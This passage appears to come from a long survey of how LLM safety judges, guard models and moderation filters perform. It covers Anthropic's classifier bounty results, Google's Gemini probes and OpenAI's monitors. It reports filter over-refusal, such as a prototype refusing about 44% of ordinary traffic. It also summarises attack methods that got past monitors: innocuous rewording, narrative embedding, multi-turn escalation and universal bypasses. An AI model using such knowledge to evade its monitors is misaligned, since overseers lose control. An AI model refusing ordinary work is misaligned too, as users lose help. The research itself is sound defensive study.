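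| Model | All policies correct | F1, 2022 collection | F1, ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% | 82.9 | 79.3 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6% | 82.9 | 79.9 |
| Safety Reasoner | 52.2% | 82.8 | 81.3 |
| gpt-5-thinking | 43.2% | 79.8 | 81.0 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 32.5% | 80.4 | 76.7 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 32.1% | 78.7 | 75.9 |

The scores in the first column are lower than the accuracy on individual policies. OpenAI doesn't give the number of policies per text, but if there were five and the errors were independent, getting every policy right for 46.3% of texts would correspond to about 86% accuracy on each policy.

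The most useful comparison is with gpt-oss, the model that OpenAI adapted to make gpt-oss-safeguard. Both can reason before they answer, so the difference between their scores measures the effect of the extra training in applying policies. That training raised scores by 12 to 14 points on the first test and 2.5 to 4 points on the public collections.

None of these tests separates implied violations from plain ones. Karne's experiment with requests does. In that experiment, gpt-oss-safeguard caught more of the indirect versions than any other monitor, but only 59% of them.

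An operator can read the judge's reasoning to see why it flagged an implied violation, but the explanation may be wrong. OpenAI did not train the reasoning directly and warns that it can contain invented content, including language that does not reflect the policy the judge was given.

### Whether the verdict follows the policy

Alloula and colleagues tested 13 judges, mostly on prompts, and found that removing the written policy changed accuracy by no more than about two points. The pattern on answers was similar. The judges had apparently learned a similar idea of what is unsafe during training, so a test with a standard policy cannot show whether a judge is using it.

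The researchers then changed the policy. One version permitted any mention of self-harm and forbade any mention of sexual content. Another forbade even neutral information about a harmful subject. On a collection in four languages, the judges should have changed over 15% of their verdicts but changed only about 5%.

The judges could follow an unfamiliar rule when it didn't conflict with their training. Given a policy that forbade only ball sports, most labelled every text correctly. The exceptions included the Claude models and a small model called Tiny Aya, which mislabelled 15% to 45% of the texts that were harmful in the ordinary sense but allowed under the sports rule. Calling the two classes "1" and "2" instead of "safe" and "unsafe" more than doubled the judges' response to the changed policies. The judges could evidently apply the new definitions, but the word "unsafe" led them to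 fall back on its usual meaning.

This is mildly encouraging for the bank, whose rule has little to do with general safety and could use the label "recommendation" instead of "unsafe". But *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found that judges are generally poor at spotting problems in advice on regulated subjects such as finance, and better at identifying explicit harm such as violence.

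Weng, Feng and Xie (2026), in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, found judges much more responsive to policy changes. They gave five judges records of AI agents' actions, first with a strict policy and then with a lenient one. Between 32% and 71% of the verdicts changed, almost all from unsafe to safe. Part of the reason is that people had labelled half the records in the pool differently under strict and lenient standards. One of Alloula and colleagues' policies was also just a stricter version of the original, and the judges still changed too few verdicts, so the kind of policy change does not explain the difference.

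### Supplying background knowledge

A judge that reasons well may still miss a hint because it lacks a fact. In *Leveraging LLMs for Context-Aware Implicit Textual and Multimodal Hate Speech Detection* (2025), Brook and Markov tried to supply such facts for the tweets in Latent Hatred. They had Gemini 2.0 Flash, a general language model, write background notes on each tweet without telling it that the notes were for detecting hate. A small classifier trained on the dataset's labels then classified each tweet. The table gives macro-F1 scores, averaged over ten runs.

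| What the classifier received | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| The tweet alone | 0.72 |
| The tweet and Wikipedia summaries | 0.70 |
| The tweet and word knowledge from the ConceptNet database | 0.74 |
| The tweet with Gemini's notes added to the text | 0.73 |
| The tweet and Gemini's notes as separate inputs | 0.75 |
| A new version of the tweet that includes the notes | 0.71 |
| No classifier: Gemini's own verdict | 0.70 |

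The best method gained three points, and ConceptNet, which doesn't reason about the particular tweet, gained two, so most of the improvement may come from extra knowledge. The experiment can't fully separate knowledge from reasoning, because the prompt asked Gemini for implied meanings and rhetorical devices as well as facts. The way the classifier received the notes mattered about as much as their content.

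Gemini's own verdicts were no better than the plain classifier's, but Gemini had not learned the labellers' habits from thousands of examples. On a collection of misogynous memes, however, Gemini's own verdicts scored 0.86, compared with 0.79 for the plain classifier and 0.85 for the classifier with notes.

The notes also caused new errors. The classifier missed 158 hateful tweets that it had caught without the notes, often because a long neutral explanation had diluted a short, openly hostile message. It also flagged 187 harmless tweets that it had previously passed. One warned readers that becoming a "groyper", a follower of an American far-right movement, would ruin their lives. The notes explained the movement's ideology, and the classifier treated the warning as hate.

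In a cleaner test of knowledge alone, Alloula and colleagues collected 194 English prompts that contain slang or refer to events after July 2024, and gave the judges short explanations of the unfamiliar terms. F1 rose by 0.06 on average; it rose by 0.09 for gpt-oss and fell slightly for Qwen3. Unrelated explanations did little harm. On prompts in other languages, where the judges already knew most of the terms, explanations gave no consistent benefit. Explaining the moon emoji in the judge's instructions would therefore probably help only if the judge did not already know how investors use it.

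### Splitting the judgment into rounds

In *Beyond the Explicit*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested two rounds of reasoning on short social media videos. In the first round, Qwen3-VL, a model that processes images and text, is given a general prompt and asked for the most likely category of harm. In the second, it is given detailed criteria and examples for that category and asked to work out what the video is really promoting. Unlike the plain model, the system also receives descriptions of the speaker's emotional tone and of background sounds.

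Their collection has 7,110 videos. One category, implicit harm, covers videos that make harmful values look normal, such as one that presents pregnancy as a reason to abandon a partner. The researchers removed the two rounds and the sound descriptions separately to measure how much each contributed.

| Two rounds | Tone and sound descriptions | F1, implicit harm | Macro-F1, all categories |
|---|---|---|---|
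| No | No | 25.1 | 58.8 |
| No | Yes | 49.6 | 64.4 |
| Yes | No | 48.9 | 68.5 |
| Yes | Yes | 55.3 | 78.0 |

For implicit harm, adding either the two rounds or the descriptions roughly doubled the score, and using both added only about six points more. Reasoning and context seem to be partial substitutes. A sarcastic tone can reveal a message that the model would otherwise have to infer from the words and pictures. Across all categories, the two rounds helped more than the descriptions. The single-round version with descriptions had the same criteria and examples as the full system, so its lower score reflects the missing second round. But the plain model's prompt may have been less detailed, which would exaggerate the gains over that model.

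The full system caught only 73 of the 172 implicitly harmful test videos (42%), compared with 27 for the plain model. False alarms in this category rose only from 16 to 19, so the system was not simply flagging videos more indiscriminately. A text filter has no tone of voice to analyze, so the third row is the better guide to how two rounds might work on chatbot answers.

### Attributing the risk step by step

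In *ThinkingGuard*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied requests that become dangerous only in combination with a picture. In their main example, a user asks for help with flying insects and includes a picture of an alcohol-based insecticide in a kitchen with an open flame.

The TriggerBench test pairs each unsafe case with a safe one that has the same request and main object but a harmless setting. A model that reacts only to the object, such as an insecticide, will therefore get one of the two wrong. The researchers kept 1,736 of the 5,600 cases for testing.

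ThinkingGuard, a guard model, works in five steps. It summarises what the user wants, lists the important objects, describes any suspicious features, analyses how the objects interact and gives a verdict. To train it, the researchers generated many chains of reasoning for each case and had a language model score each step on its accuracy, its logic and whether the image supported it. They then trained the guard to prefer the best chains over flawed ones.

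The F1 and recall figures below are the published averages over nine kinds of harm. The false-positive rates are estimates, which follow from the scores for each kind of harm if each has as many safe cases as unsafe ones:

false-positive rate = 2 × recall / F1 − 1 − recall.

| Model | F1 | Recall | Estimated false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.642 | 62% | 23% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.676 | 59% | 11% |
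| ShieldVLM | 0.634 | 74% | 59% |
| GuardReasoner-VL | 0.361 | 28% | 13% |
| ThinkingGuard | 0.764 | 87% | 40% |
| A filter that flags everything | 0.667 | 100% | 100% |

GuardReasoner-VL also writes out its reasoning, but it caught barely a quarter of the unsafe cases. Reasoning evidently isn't enough if training did not cover this kind of risk.

ThinkingGuard has the best F1, but on a test like this F1 favors frequent flagging so strongly that a filter which flags everything scores higher than GPT-5.1. ThinkingGuard's recall exceeds its false-positive rate by about 47 points, compared with about 48 for Claude. ThinkingGuard may therefore flag more readily without being better at telling dangerous cases from safe ones. A comparison at equal false-positive rates would settle this, but Zhang and colleagues did not publish one.

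The researchers also removed parts of the system and averaged the results over several tests of implicit risk. Without the written analysis, recall fell from 75% to 51%, but accuracy fell only from 78% to 75%. The analysis must therefore have added many false alarms while catching more real risks. The base model without ThinkingGuard's training had an accuracy of 67%, so training improved accuracy more than the written analysis did. Unlike its rivals, ThinkingGuard had also been trained on cases built the same way as the test. On MSSBench, which it had not been trained on, it was only two points more accurate than ShieldVLM. All these cases are requests, so they do not test whether step-by-step attribution would catch a hint in an answer.

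### Style, apologies and the wording of instructions

If a judge responds to meaning, its verdict shouldn't depend on style. In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) used a language model to rewrite 100 answers, half of them harmful, as bullet points, news and stories. People who labelled the new versions agreed almost perfectly with the original labels. The study tested four judges, all of them guard models trained for safety rather than reasoning judges.

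| Judge | Missed, original | Missed, bullet points | Missed, news | Missed, story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 12% | 14% | 24% | 36% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 50% | 48% | 52% | 70% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 4% | 2% | 4% | 2% |
| WildGuard | 2% | 2% | 2% | 12% |

The story versions accounted for most of the decline in performance. WildGuard missed only five more of the 50 harmful answers when they were written as stories, but the HarmBench classifier missed twelve more. Llama Guard missed no more stories than originals, though it wrongly flagged 18% of the harmless stories, up from 12%.

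Apologies can mislead general language models, much as refusals mislead guard models. *Safer or Luckier?* tested 11 judges on which of two answers was safer when they differed only by an added apology, so the correct reply was a tie. GPT-4 Turbo almost always preferred the apologetic version, Command R Plus nearly always recognised the tie, and Command R tended to prefer the version without an apology. When the judges compared answers from two different models, adding apologies to one model's answers changed its win rate by at most 15 points. The judges date from 2024 or earlier, and a filter judges one answer at a time rather than comparing two, so the figures do not show how many violations a current judge would miss.

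The wording of the judge's instructions also affects its verdicts. Zhang (2026), in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, wrote 12 versions of one instruction, all with the same definition of harm, and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 judge six models' answers to 400 harmful requests. The share of DeepSeek V3's answers judged harmful ranged from 13% to 38% across the versions.

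Copyright was by far the most sensitive category, with a range of 40 points. Misinformation was next, with a range of five. Zhang's explanation is that people can disagree about whether a paraphrase of a protected text is harmful. If so, a judge's instructions matter most for paraphrases, which an exact-match filter misses. Results for harassment didn't vary, but the judge found no harassment in any answer, so this isn't evidence of stability.

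Six of the versions told the judge to split each answer into separate claims and flag it if any claim gave usable dangerous information. On average, they flagged 10.7% of answers as harmful, against 13.6% for versions that asked for one overall assessment. A claim-by-claim check could well miss the pension remark, which only states a fact about somebody's mother. Zhang had no human labels, so the higher rate from overall assessments may reflect better detection or more false alarms.

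Weng and colleagues required three annotators to agree that each rewording kept the policy's meaning. They also subtracted the verdict changes that occur when a judge reruns without any rewording. Moving the exceptions to the front of the policy still changed 9.1% of DeepSeek-V3.2's verdicts and 6.4% of Claude Haiku 4.5's. Changes in sentence structure had the largest effect on Gemini 3 Flash, altering 10.4% of its verdicts. GPT-5.6-sol, the one large model they tested, showed no changes beyond those from rerunning, which suggests that stronger models handle rewording better.

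Some of these effects make a judge flag harmless material. Adding irrelevant details to the policy, such as version numbers and committee notes, changed 2.5% to 10.5% of verdicts, mostly from safe to unsafe. Weng and colleagues suggest that such details make a policy look stricter. In another case, a judge repeatedly marked an agent's correct refusal of an illegal request as unsafe, but marked it as safe after an unrelated exception was moved elsewhere in the policy.

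### Verdicts that change between runs

Judges can also give different verdicts on identical input. In the study by Weng and colleagues, between 0.7% and 6.8% of repeated verdicts disagreed, even with random sampling turned off. GPT-5.6-sol was among the less consistent, at 6.3%. *Safer or Luckier?* traces part of this inconsistency to servers grouping incoming requests differently each time, which introduces tiny numerical differences that affect the verdict only when the judge is close to undecided.

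Implied violations are more likely than plain ones to be close cases, which a judge may decide differently each time it runs. In *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026), a judge compared answers from two models of nearly equal quality, and 21.2% of the outcomes changed on an identical rerun. Comparing answers is a different task from applying a policy, so the rate for a filter could be higher or lower.

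An operator can run the judge several times and take the majority verdict. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) found that it took 11 runs on average for the majority verdict to have a 95% chance of matching the majority of 50 runs. But voting reduces only random variation. If a judge usually classifies the pension remark as small talk, a vote over more runs will pass the remark more consistently.

In Weng and colleagues' study, rewording the policy changed mostly different verdicts for each model, so combining different judges might correct some of their errors. In *Safer or Luckier?*, a jury of three models chosen for their opposite biases was more reliable than most single judges, but apologies and the order of the answers still influenced its verdicts.

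### Delay and cost

ThinkingGuard took 3.5 seconds and wrote 352 tokens for each case. In the same tests, GPT-5.1 took 13.4 seconds and Claude Sonnet 4.6 took 17.5. A judge that needs the whole answer adds that delay after the chatbot finishes writing, so the user would wait several seconds to see even a short answer such as "Buy X."

A service that delivers a million answers a day and runs a 3.5-second judge on each would need about 40 machines working around the clock if each machine handled one answer at a time. Taking 11 votes per answer would require about 450. Real systems process many answers together, which lowers these numbers, but 11 votes still take 11 times as much computation as one. A second round of reasoning or a separate model that writes background notes adds more computation.

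OpenAI says safety reasoning used up to 16% of total computing power in some of its 2025 launches. The company starts new products with strict policies and a lot of computation, then adjusts the policies as it learns which risks occur in practice. For image generation and the video model Sora 2, Safety Reasoner assesses the output in stages and can block it in real time.

Elsewhere, OpenAI sometimes runs the judge while it delivers the answer and intervenes later if the judge finds a violation. This avoids the delay and may be enough when the harm takes time, such as when a user needs many answers to complete a dangerous project. It works less well for the pension remark, which the user may have understood and acted on before the verdict arrives. To stop such a remark, the operator must hold the answer until the judge finishes, or rely on a faster filter to decide which answers to hold.

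## Red-team and production data from deployed filters

Anthropic has published the fullest record of a system in which a fast filter selects what a slower one checks, mainly in two papers from January 2025 and January 2026. The papers cover filters called Constitutional Classifiers, which enforce a policy against helping with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The data come from ordinary users' traffic and from red-teaming, in which people try to break a system on its operator's behalf.

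### The 2025 system

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (*Constitutional Classifiers*, 2025) used one filter for prompts and another for answers. They trained both using a "constitution", a written list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. A language model wrote prompts covering the list, along with harmful and harmless answers to them. The researchers then translated these examples, paraphrased them and recast them in the style of known attacks, so the training data included the same violation in many wordings. They also trained the prompt filter to block attempts to agree on a code with the model. The answer filter estimates at every token how likely the complete answer is to be harmful, and stops the answer once the estimate passes a threshold.

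In the first test, about 183 active participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours trying to get a prototype to answer ten forbidden questions, for a prize of up to $15,000. A language model graded each answer by how much of the detail in an unguarded model's answer it contained. None of the 113 reports contained at least half that detail on all ten questions. But the prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which is far too much for a real product.

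The most successful reports mainly used two strategies. In one, participants reworded forbidden questions to look innocent and earned points for any technical detail in the answers. In the other, they obtained very long answers, which matched more of the grader's checklist. Sharma and colleagues argue that both strategies exploited the grading more than the filters, because many high-scoring answers were much less useful than an unguarded model's. A reworded question that has lost its harmful purpose is no longer a paraphrase, and the filter may be right to let it through. The scores alone don't distinguish those cases from real misses.

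Sharma and colleagues also measured what each filter contributed, using a random tenth of the participants' prompts. With only Claude's own training as a defense, about 14% of these prompts succeeded. Adding the prompt filter cut that to 2%, and then adding the answer filter cut it to 0.5%. The answer filter stopped about three quarters of the attacks that got past the prompt filter.

A later version used smaller models and a policy limited to chemical weapons. It blocked over 95% of a set of automatically generated attacks, compared with 14% for Claude alone, and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. The refusal rate in a sample of 5,000 real conversations rose by 0.38 percentage points (about 19 conversations), which was not statistically significant.

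In February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to attack a guarded model. The model withstood attacks from 339 people for five days, but in the last two days four of them got it to answer all eight questions. One of the four used a universal bypass, a single strategy that works across the questions. An automatic grader gave participants feedback on their attempts, which made the task easier than a real attack.

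### Reading the answer with its prompt

Further testing showed that some answers looked harmless unless read with their prompts, so Cunningham and colleagues replaced the two filters with an exchange classifier. They reused their standard prompt filter, without special training, and gave it the answer as well as the prompt. It cost 50% more to run than the old pair because a larger model now read every answer.

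They then compared the two designs by counting high-risk vulnerabilities, meaning strategies that produced answers at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's on six or more of eight questions. Participants found 13 in 695,000 queries to the old system and 2 in 226,000 queries to the exchange classifier. The rate per query fell by more than half, but the counts are small enough that chance may have affected the comparison.

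Suppose that both systems were equally easy to break. The exchange classifier received 226,000 of the 921,000 queries, so each of the 15 vulnerabilities had a 24.5% chance of turning up there. The probability that two or fewer did is

P(X ≤ 2) = 0.755^15 + 15 × 0.245 × 0.755^14 + 105 × 0.245² × 0.755^13 ≈ 0.015 + 0.071 + 0.163 ≈ 0.25.

Equally weak systems would therefore produce a split at least this favourable about one time in four. The calculation also treats discoveries as independent, so the evidence is weaker still if one skilled person found several of the 13.

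The two systems also guarded different models, Claude Sonnet 3.7 for the old one and Claude Opus 4 for the new one. Cunningham and colleagues doubt that this matters much, because earlier results suggested that the filters largely determine how hard a guarded model is to break. The old answer filter was also smaller than the exchange classifier, so some of the improvement may come from a more capable classifier rather than from access to the prompt.

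Red-team counts also can't show whether the exchange classifier evaluates the answer or relies mostly on the prompt, as Lenin and colleagues' filter did before they corrected it.

### The cascade and the probe

To save computation, Cunningham and colleagues next put a smaller exchange classifier in front of the main one. It screened all traffic and passed on about 10%. The small classifier can flag an exchange even when unsure, because a false alarm only triggers a second check. The final system replaced it with an activation probe, which needs almost no extra computation because it reuses numbers that the protected model has already computed.

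Training a probe to score unfinished answers is difficult because each label applies to a whole exchange. In the bank example, a reply might open with plain facts about X and end by recommending it. If the same opening appears equally often in permitted and forbidden answers, ordinary training pushes its score toward 0.5. Cunningham and colleagues avoid this by weighting the training error at each token:

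w_t = exp(z_t) / Σ exp(z),

where z_t is the probe's raw score at token t, averaged over the last 16 tokens. If an answer had only three positions, with scores of −3, −3 and 2, their weights would be 0.7%, 0.7% and 98.7%. The probe can then give the harmless opening a low score at almost no penalty.

The averaging keeps one odd token from stopping an answer. It suits long technical instructions, which show evidence of harm over many tokens in a row, but it might work less well on a hint of seven or eight words in the middle of a longer reply.

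The probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to the main classifier, and the system combines their scores:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score.

On about 7,000 red-team exchanges, a probe combined with a classifier caught more attacks than either did alone. The probe's scores were also less similar to the classifier's than two text classifiers' scores were to each other. Karne, whose probes responded strongly to explicitness, found that combining monitors helped little on softly worded requests.

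The table compares the four systems. Computing cost is relative to the old pair of filters.

| System | Red-team queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per million queries | Computing cost | Traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate filters | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 | 100% | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 8.8 | 150% | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 | 28% | 0.036% |
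| Probe and classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 5.1 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

The final system clearly saves compute, using about a fortieth as much as the single exchange classifier. Its robustness is harder to establish. Participants spent an estimated 1,736 hours attacking it and found no universal bypass and one high-risk vulnerability, which took 30 hours to find. If the system were no more robust than the separate filters, a result this good would still occur about 15% of the time.

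Together, the three newer systems had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the old one. Chance would produce a gap that large less than 5% of the time. This is better evidence that the newer designs as a group are harder to break, although nobody planned the comparison in advance.

Anthropic also changed the programme before testing the last two systems. It replaced four of the eight questions, stopped charging queries against participants' credits and cut the rewards for strategies that answered fewer questions. Participants may send more queries per discovery when queries are free, and lower rewards may discourage them from reporting partial success. Either effect would reduce the measured rate even if the filter had not improved. Participants also received practice questions with the grading criteria, which probably made them more effective.

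No bounty participant found a universal bypass of the two-stage cascade, but Cunningham and colleagues disclose in a footnote that experts outside the bounty programme found some, with substantial effort and automated tools. The conference version of their paper presents the cascade as the production system, so the experts had broken a design intended for real use. The final system has no recorded universal bypass, but it was tested in the same kind of programme, with about a third as many queries.

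### What a low flag rate means

In December 2025, Cunningham and colleagues ran the final system on Claude Sonnet 4.5's production traffic for a month, and it flagged 0.05% of queries. Anthropic calls this an 87% drop from the original system, but the baseline for that figure is the 0.38% from the 2025 sample of 5,000 conversations. Cunningham and colleagues' own version of the old design refused only 0.073% on production traffic, which would make the drop about a third, and the two intermediate systems refused even less. The measurements also come from different models and periods, so small differences between them mean little.

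Still, 0.05% is very low, and it has to be because violations are rare. Suppose a service handles a million exchanges, of which 100 break the policy. Its filter has a false-positive rate of 1% and a recall of 26%, which was Qwen3Guard's recall on the indirect requests that Gemma answered. It would produce

100 × 0.26 = 26 catches and 999,900 × 0.01 ≈ 10,000 false alarms.

A reviewer would have to read about 386 flagged exchanges to find each real violation. At a flag rate of 0.05%, the filter flags only 500 exchanges, so even if all of them were harmless, there would be a twentieth as many false alarms.

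Companies can't calculate recall from the flag rate, because those 500 flags could include all 100 violations or none. They would also have to read traffic that the filter had passed, and in this example 10,000 such exchanges would contain at most about one violation. They therefore estimate recall from red-teaming and specially built test sets, even though paid attackers behave differently from ordinary users.

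### One narrow policy

The flag rate is low partly because few conversations come near the subject of weapons. A bank's customers often ask about investments, so a filter for investment recommendations would face far more borderline answers. Sharma and colleagues saw some of this effect within their own subject, where false alarms increased more noticeably on harmless chemistry questions than on general traffic.

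The results also depend on the kind of violation tested. Red-team graders counted an answer only if it supplied much of the technical detail that an unguarded model would give. An answer can disguise such detail but can hardly leave it implied, because a reader who could infer it would not need to ask. Disguise can also make answers less accurate. Claude Opus 4's score on a test of advanced science fell from 74% to 32% under one attack on the older filters and to 49% under another.

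Unlike weapons instructions, a hint about a share, a group or a named person can achieve its purpose in one sentence without any technical detail. Whether a remark is defamatory may also depend on facts outside the conversation. A filter's success against weapons instructions is therefore weak evidence of how well filters detect hate, advice or defamation.

### Google's probes for Gemini

Google's closest counterpart is *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026). It tests filters that detect requests for help with cyberattacks, and its findings informed the probes Google now uses in Gemini. The filters read only prompts, but the paper reports results separately for plain and reworded requests.

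For the reworded set, Gemini 2.5 Pro embedded each harmful request in a narrative. An automatic check confirmed that the model's response was harmful, to guard against rewrites that had lost their harmful meaning. Another set contained conversations that began innocently and became malicious over several turns. The false-alarm columns cover ordinary coding prompts and harmless questions about computer security.

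| Filter | False alarms, coding | False alarms, security | Missed, short request | Missed, several turns | Missed, narrative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as judge | 0.3% | 14.1% | 8.6% | 13.5% | 20.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro as judge | 0.2% | 6.7% | 16.0% | 20.9% | 33.9% |
| Selected probe | 0.7% | 6.7% | 8.6% | 26.3% | 42.5% |
| Simple linear probe | 1.1% | 11.4% | 13.7% | 63.3% | 47.6% |

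Rewording more than doubled each judge's misses and increased the selected probe's misses about fivefold. The probe matches Flash on short requests, so an operator who tested only those would see no loss from swapping one for the other. The check kept only narratives that drew a harmful response, so the test concentrates on requests where a filter is most needed.

The selected probe was designed to find a harmful passage in a long prompt. A simple linear probe averages its scores over all tokens, so harmless text can outweigh a short harmful request. If ten tokens in a row score 5 and the other 990 score −1, the average is −0.94 and the prompt passes. The selected probe takes the highest weighted average in any run of ten tokens, which here is 5. The simple probe missed 99% of the attacks in very long prompts, and the selected probe missed 3%. But looking for the worst passage also gives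 a filter more chances to raise a false alarm, and some related designs flagged between 44% and 82% of long harmless prompts.

Kramár and colleagues chose each probe's threshold to minimise a weighted error that counted a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as much as a missed attack. The selected probe's combined test error was only 2.6%, but that figure does not show how many narrative requests the probe missed.

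They also built a cascade that consulted Gemini 2.5 Flash when the probe was unsure, which happened on about 8% of prompts. The cascade had a lower combined error than either part alone, though the margins of uncertainty overlapped. None of their methods greatly reduced the success of attackers who adapt to the filter.

### OpenAI's two-stage monitor

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) gives test results for a two-stage biology filter that checks prompts, answers and the agent's use of outside tools. The first stage, a fast topic classifier, had 96% recall on data resembling real traffic. The second stage, a reasoning model, had 84% recall on a deliberately hard set of borderline cases and attacks that an earlier version had missed. About a third of its flags on that set were wrong.

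If both recall figures applied to the same material and the errors were independent, the pair would catch about 80% of violations. It would probably catch a larger share of ordinary violations, because the second test was built from hard cases. A topic classifier may also be a sensible first stage for detecting hints, since the purpose of a text is easier to hide than its subject.

The UK's AI Security Institute found seven universal attacks that worked on early versions of the system, and OpenAI patched all of them. The institute had access to the monitor's written reasoning and the text of its policy, which ordinary attackers lack. Specialists with enough time and access also bypassed Anthropic's cascade.

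OpenAI also tests conversations about self-harm and violence in which the user's intent becomes clear only from the whole exchange (*GPT-6 Astra System Card*, 2026). GPT-6 Astra responded more safely than its predecessor on every test set. OpenAI ran these tests on the model itself and repeated them with a safeguard that collects warning signs across conversations. The scores measure how safely the model replies, so better training can raise them even if a filter's recall on implied violations stays the same.

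## Audits of moderation services and published platform decisions

Anthropic, Google and OpenAI mostly tested their own filters. Outsiders seldom learn how a commercial filter works, but they can send it texts and record how it classifies them. Several teams have tested moderation services this way, which websites use to check what people post. The teams used online posts, web sentences and labelled statements rather than chatbot conversations, so the results are only indirect evidence about chatbot answers.

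### Five services and five million queries

In *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) sent over five million queries to five services between March and August 2024. They used four labelled English collections. The hate is mostly implied in ToxiGen and Social Bias Frames, and mostly explicit in HateXplain and Civil Comments. Each cell in the table gives the share of hateful texts the service missed, then the share of harmless texts it flagged.

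| Service | ToxiGen | Social Bias Frames | HateXplain | Civil Comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Comprehend | 52% / 7% | 25% / 13% | 20% / 44% | 8% / 8% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 33% / 6% | 53% / 9% | 9% / 41% | 26% / 17% |
| Google Natural Language | 36% / 39% | 22% / 50% | 4% / 77% | 2% / 58% |
| Microsoft Azure | 64% / 16% | 42% / 32% | 10% / 61% | 28% / 20% |
| Perspective | 75% / 1% | 55% / 22% | 21% / 42% | 21% / 3% |

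The 33% miss rate reported for OpenAI on ToxiGen is probably a misprint. Half the statements are hateful, so missing 33% of those and flagging 6% of the rest would give an accuracy of about 81%. The published accuracy is 70%, which fits a miss rate of about 54%.

With either figure, every service missed a larger share of the hate in each implicit collection than in either explicit one. Vocabulary may explain part of the gap. On HateXplain, the services also flagged between 41% and 77% of the harmless posts, so they may have flagged the hateful ones because of alarming words.

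How much a filter catches also depends on its threshold. Perspective separated ToxiGen's hateful statements from the rest better than Amazon did, with an AUROC of 0.83 against 0.79, but caught only about half as many of them. If 100 of 10,000 such statements were hateful, Amazon would catch 48 and wrongly flag about 713, while Perspective would catch 25 and wrongly flag about 119. A customer could lower Perspective's threshold to catch more, but Hartmann and colleagues found that most providers give little guidance on how to set one.

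A provider's own test results can also overstate how well its service works on other data. Jigsaw, the Google subsidiary that runs Perspective, reports AUROCs of 0.97 to 0.99 for it. Hartmann and colleagues measured 0.97 on Civil Comments, a collection Jigsaw published, but only 0.70 to 0.83 on the other three.

Two of the researchers read 1,086 missed texts and 928 wrongly flagged ones to find out why the services failed. Depending on the service, they attributed 19% to 28% of the misses to implicit hate and another 8% to 15% to a paraphrased name for the target. One ToxiGen statement, for example, ties a person's worth to the melanin in their skin without mentioning race. Unusual spelling explained at most 3% of the misses. The researchers also judged 7% to 12% of the missed texts not to be hateful, so some of the measured misses are labeling errors.

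The services relied heavily on the names of groups, which helps explain both the false alarms and the misses. ToxiGen's test set had 400 statements about Jewish people, 200 of them harmless. Google's service flagged 385 of the 400, which must include at least 185 harmless ones. For some groups, the service's false-positive rate reached 99%. A service that relies on a group's name loses its main clue when a writer leaves the name out.

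These figures describe the services as they were in 2024. Hartmann and colleagues repeated their main tests after about three months and got consistent results. However, providers can change a service without notice, and several do not disclose which version is running.

### Reworded comments

Achara and Chhabra (2025), in *Watching the AI Watchdogs*, tested whether four services gave similar verdicts on reworded comments. In one version, they translated a sentence of each comment into German and back. In the other, GPT-3.5 Turbo rewrote the comment. They then measured

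change = |share flagged before − share flagged after|.

The table gives the range across five sets of comments, in percentage points.

| Service | Translated and back | Rewritten by GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Moderation | 4.7–5.7 | 20–32 |
| Perspective | 1.3–2.6 | 7–14 |
| Google Natural Language | 2.8–6.4 | 9–17 |
| Clarifai | 1.7–2.9 | 5–13 |

This measure can hide a lot of inconsistency. If rewording removed 20 flags from 100 comments and added 10 new ones, the change would be 10 points even though 30 verdicts had changed. Achara and Chhabra also published the changes in each direction for a set of political comments from Reddit. Only 35% of the comments that OpenAI's service had flagged were still flagged after GPT-3.5 rewrote them.

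Rewriting made some of the comments harmless, so losing those flags was correct. Achara and Chhabra read rewritten versions of 100 harmful Reddit comments and judged that 16 were no longer harmful. That is too few to explain a 65% loss of flags, unless they counted as harmful many comments that OpenAI's policy allows.

Their examples suggest this may be part of the explanation. One rewrite turned "crap" into "low-quality products", and another turned a "nasty" woman into a "fierce" one. Under a rule against insults or swearing, the wording is part of the violation, so a politer version may really comply. But a recommendation to buy a share breaks the bank's policy however politely the writer words it.

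### Filters and guard models that disagree

Different filters can also disagree about the same text. In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) compared three guard models with four filters for cleaning training data. The test sentences came from web pages that mention people's gender or origin, and the guard models received them as user input.

Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement corrected for chance, was 0.60 between Qwen3Guard and another guard, MD-Judge. Llama Guard 3 reached only 0.30 with Qwen3Guard and 0.34 with MD-Judge. Qwen3Guard and MD-Judge each agreed more with a plain list of sexual words, at about 0.50, than with Llama Guard 3.

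A guard can agree with a word list without working like one. Web sentences with sexual words often are sexual content, so a guard that classified sentences perfectly by meaning would flag many of the same ones. The guards also enforce different policies. On sentences that none of the four filters had flagged, 69% of Llama Guard's flags concerned intellectual property or privacy, while 75% of MD-Judge's concerned toxicity and the portrayal of groups. When two guards disagree, both may be applying their own policies correctly.

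Two linguistics students also read 500 of the sentences and would have kept 91% of those that a guard had flagged. That figure is not a false-positive rate, because the sample contained extra cases of disagreement and the students were judging whether to remove a text from training data, not whether it broke a guard's policy. For instance, they wanted to keep some advertisements for sexual services so that sex workers would remain visible in the data, but a guard whose policy forbids sexual content should flag those advertisements.

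### The Knin cartoon

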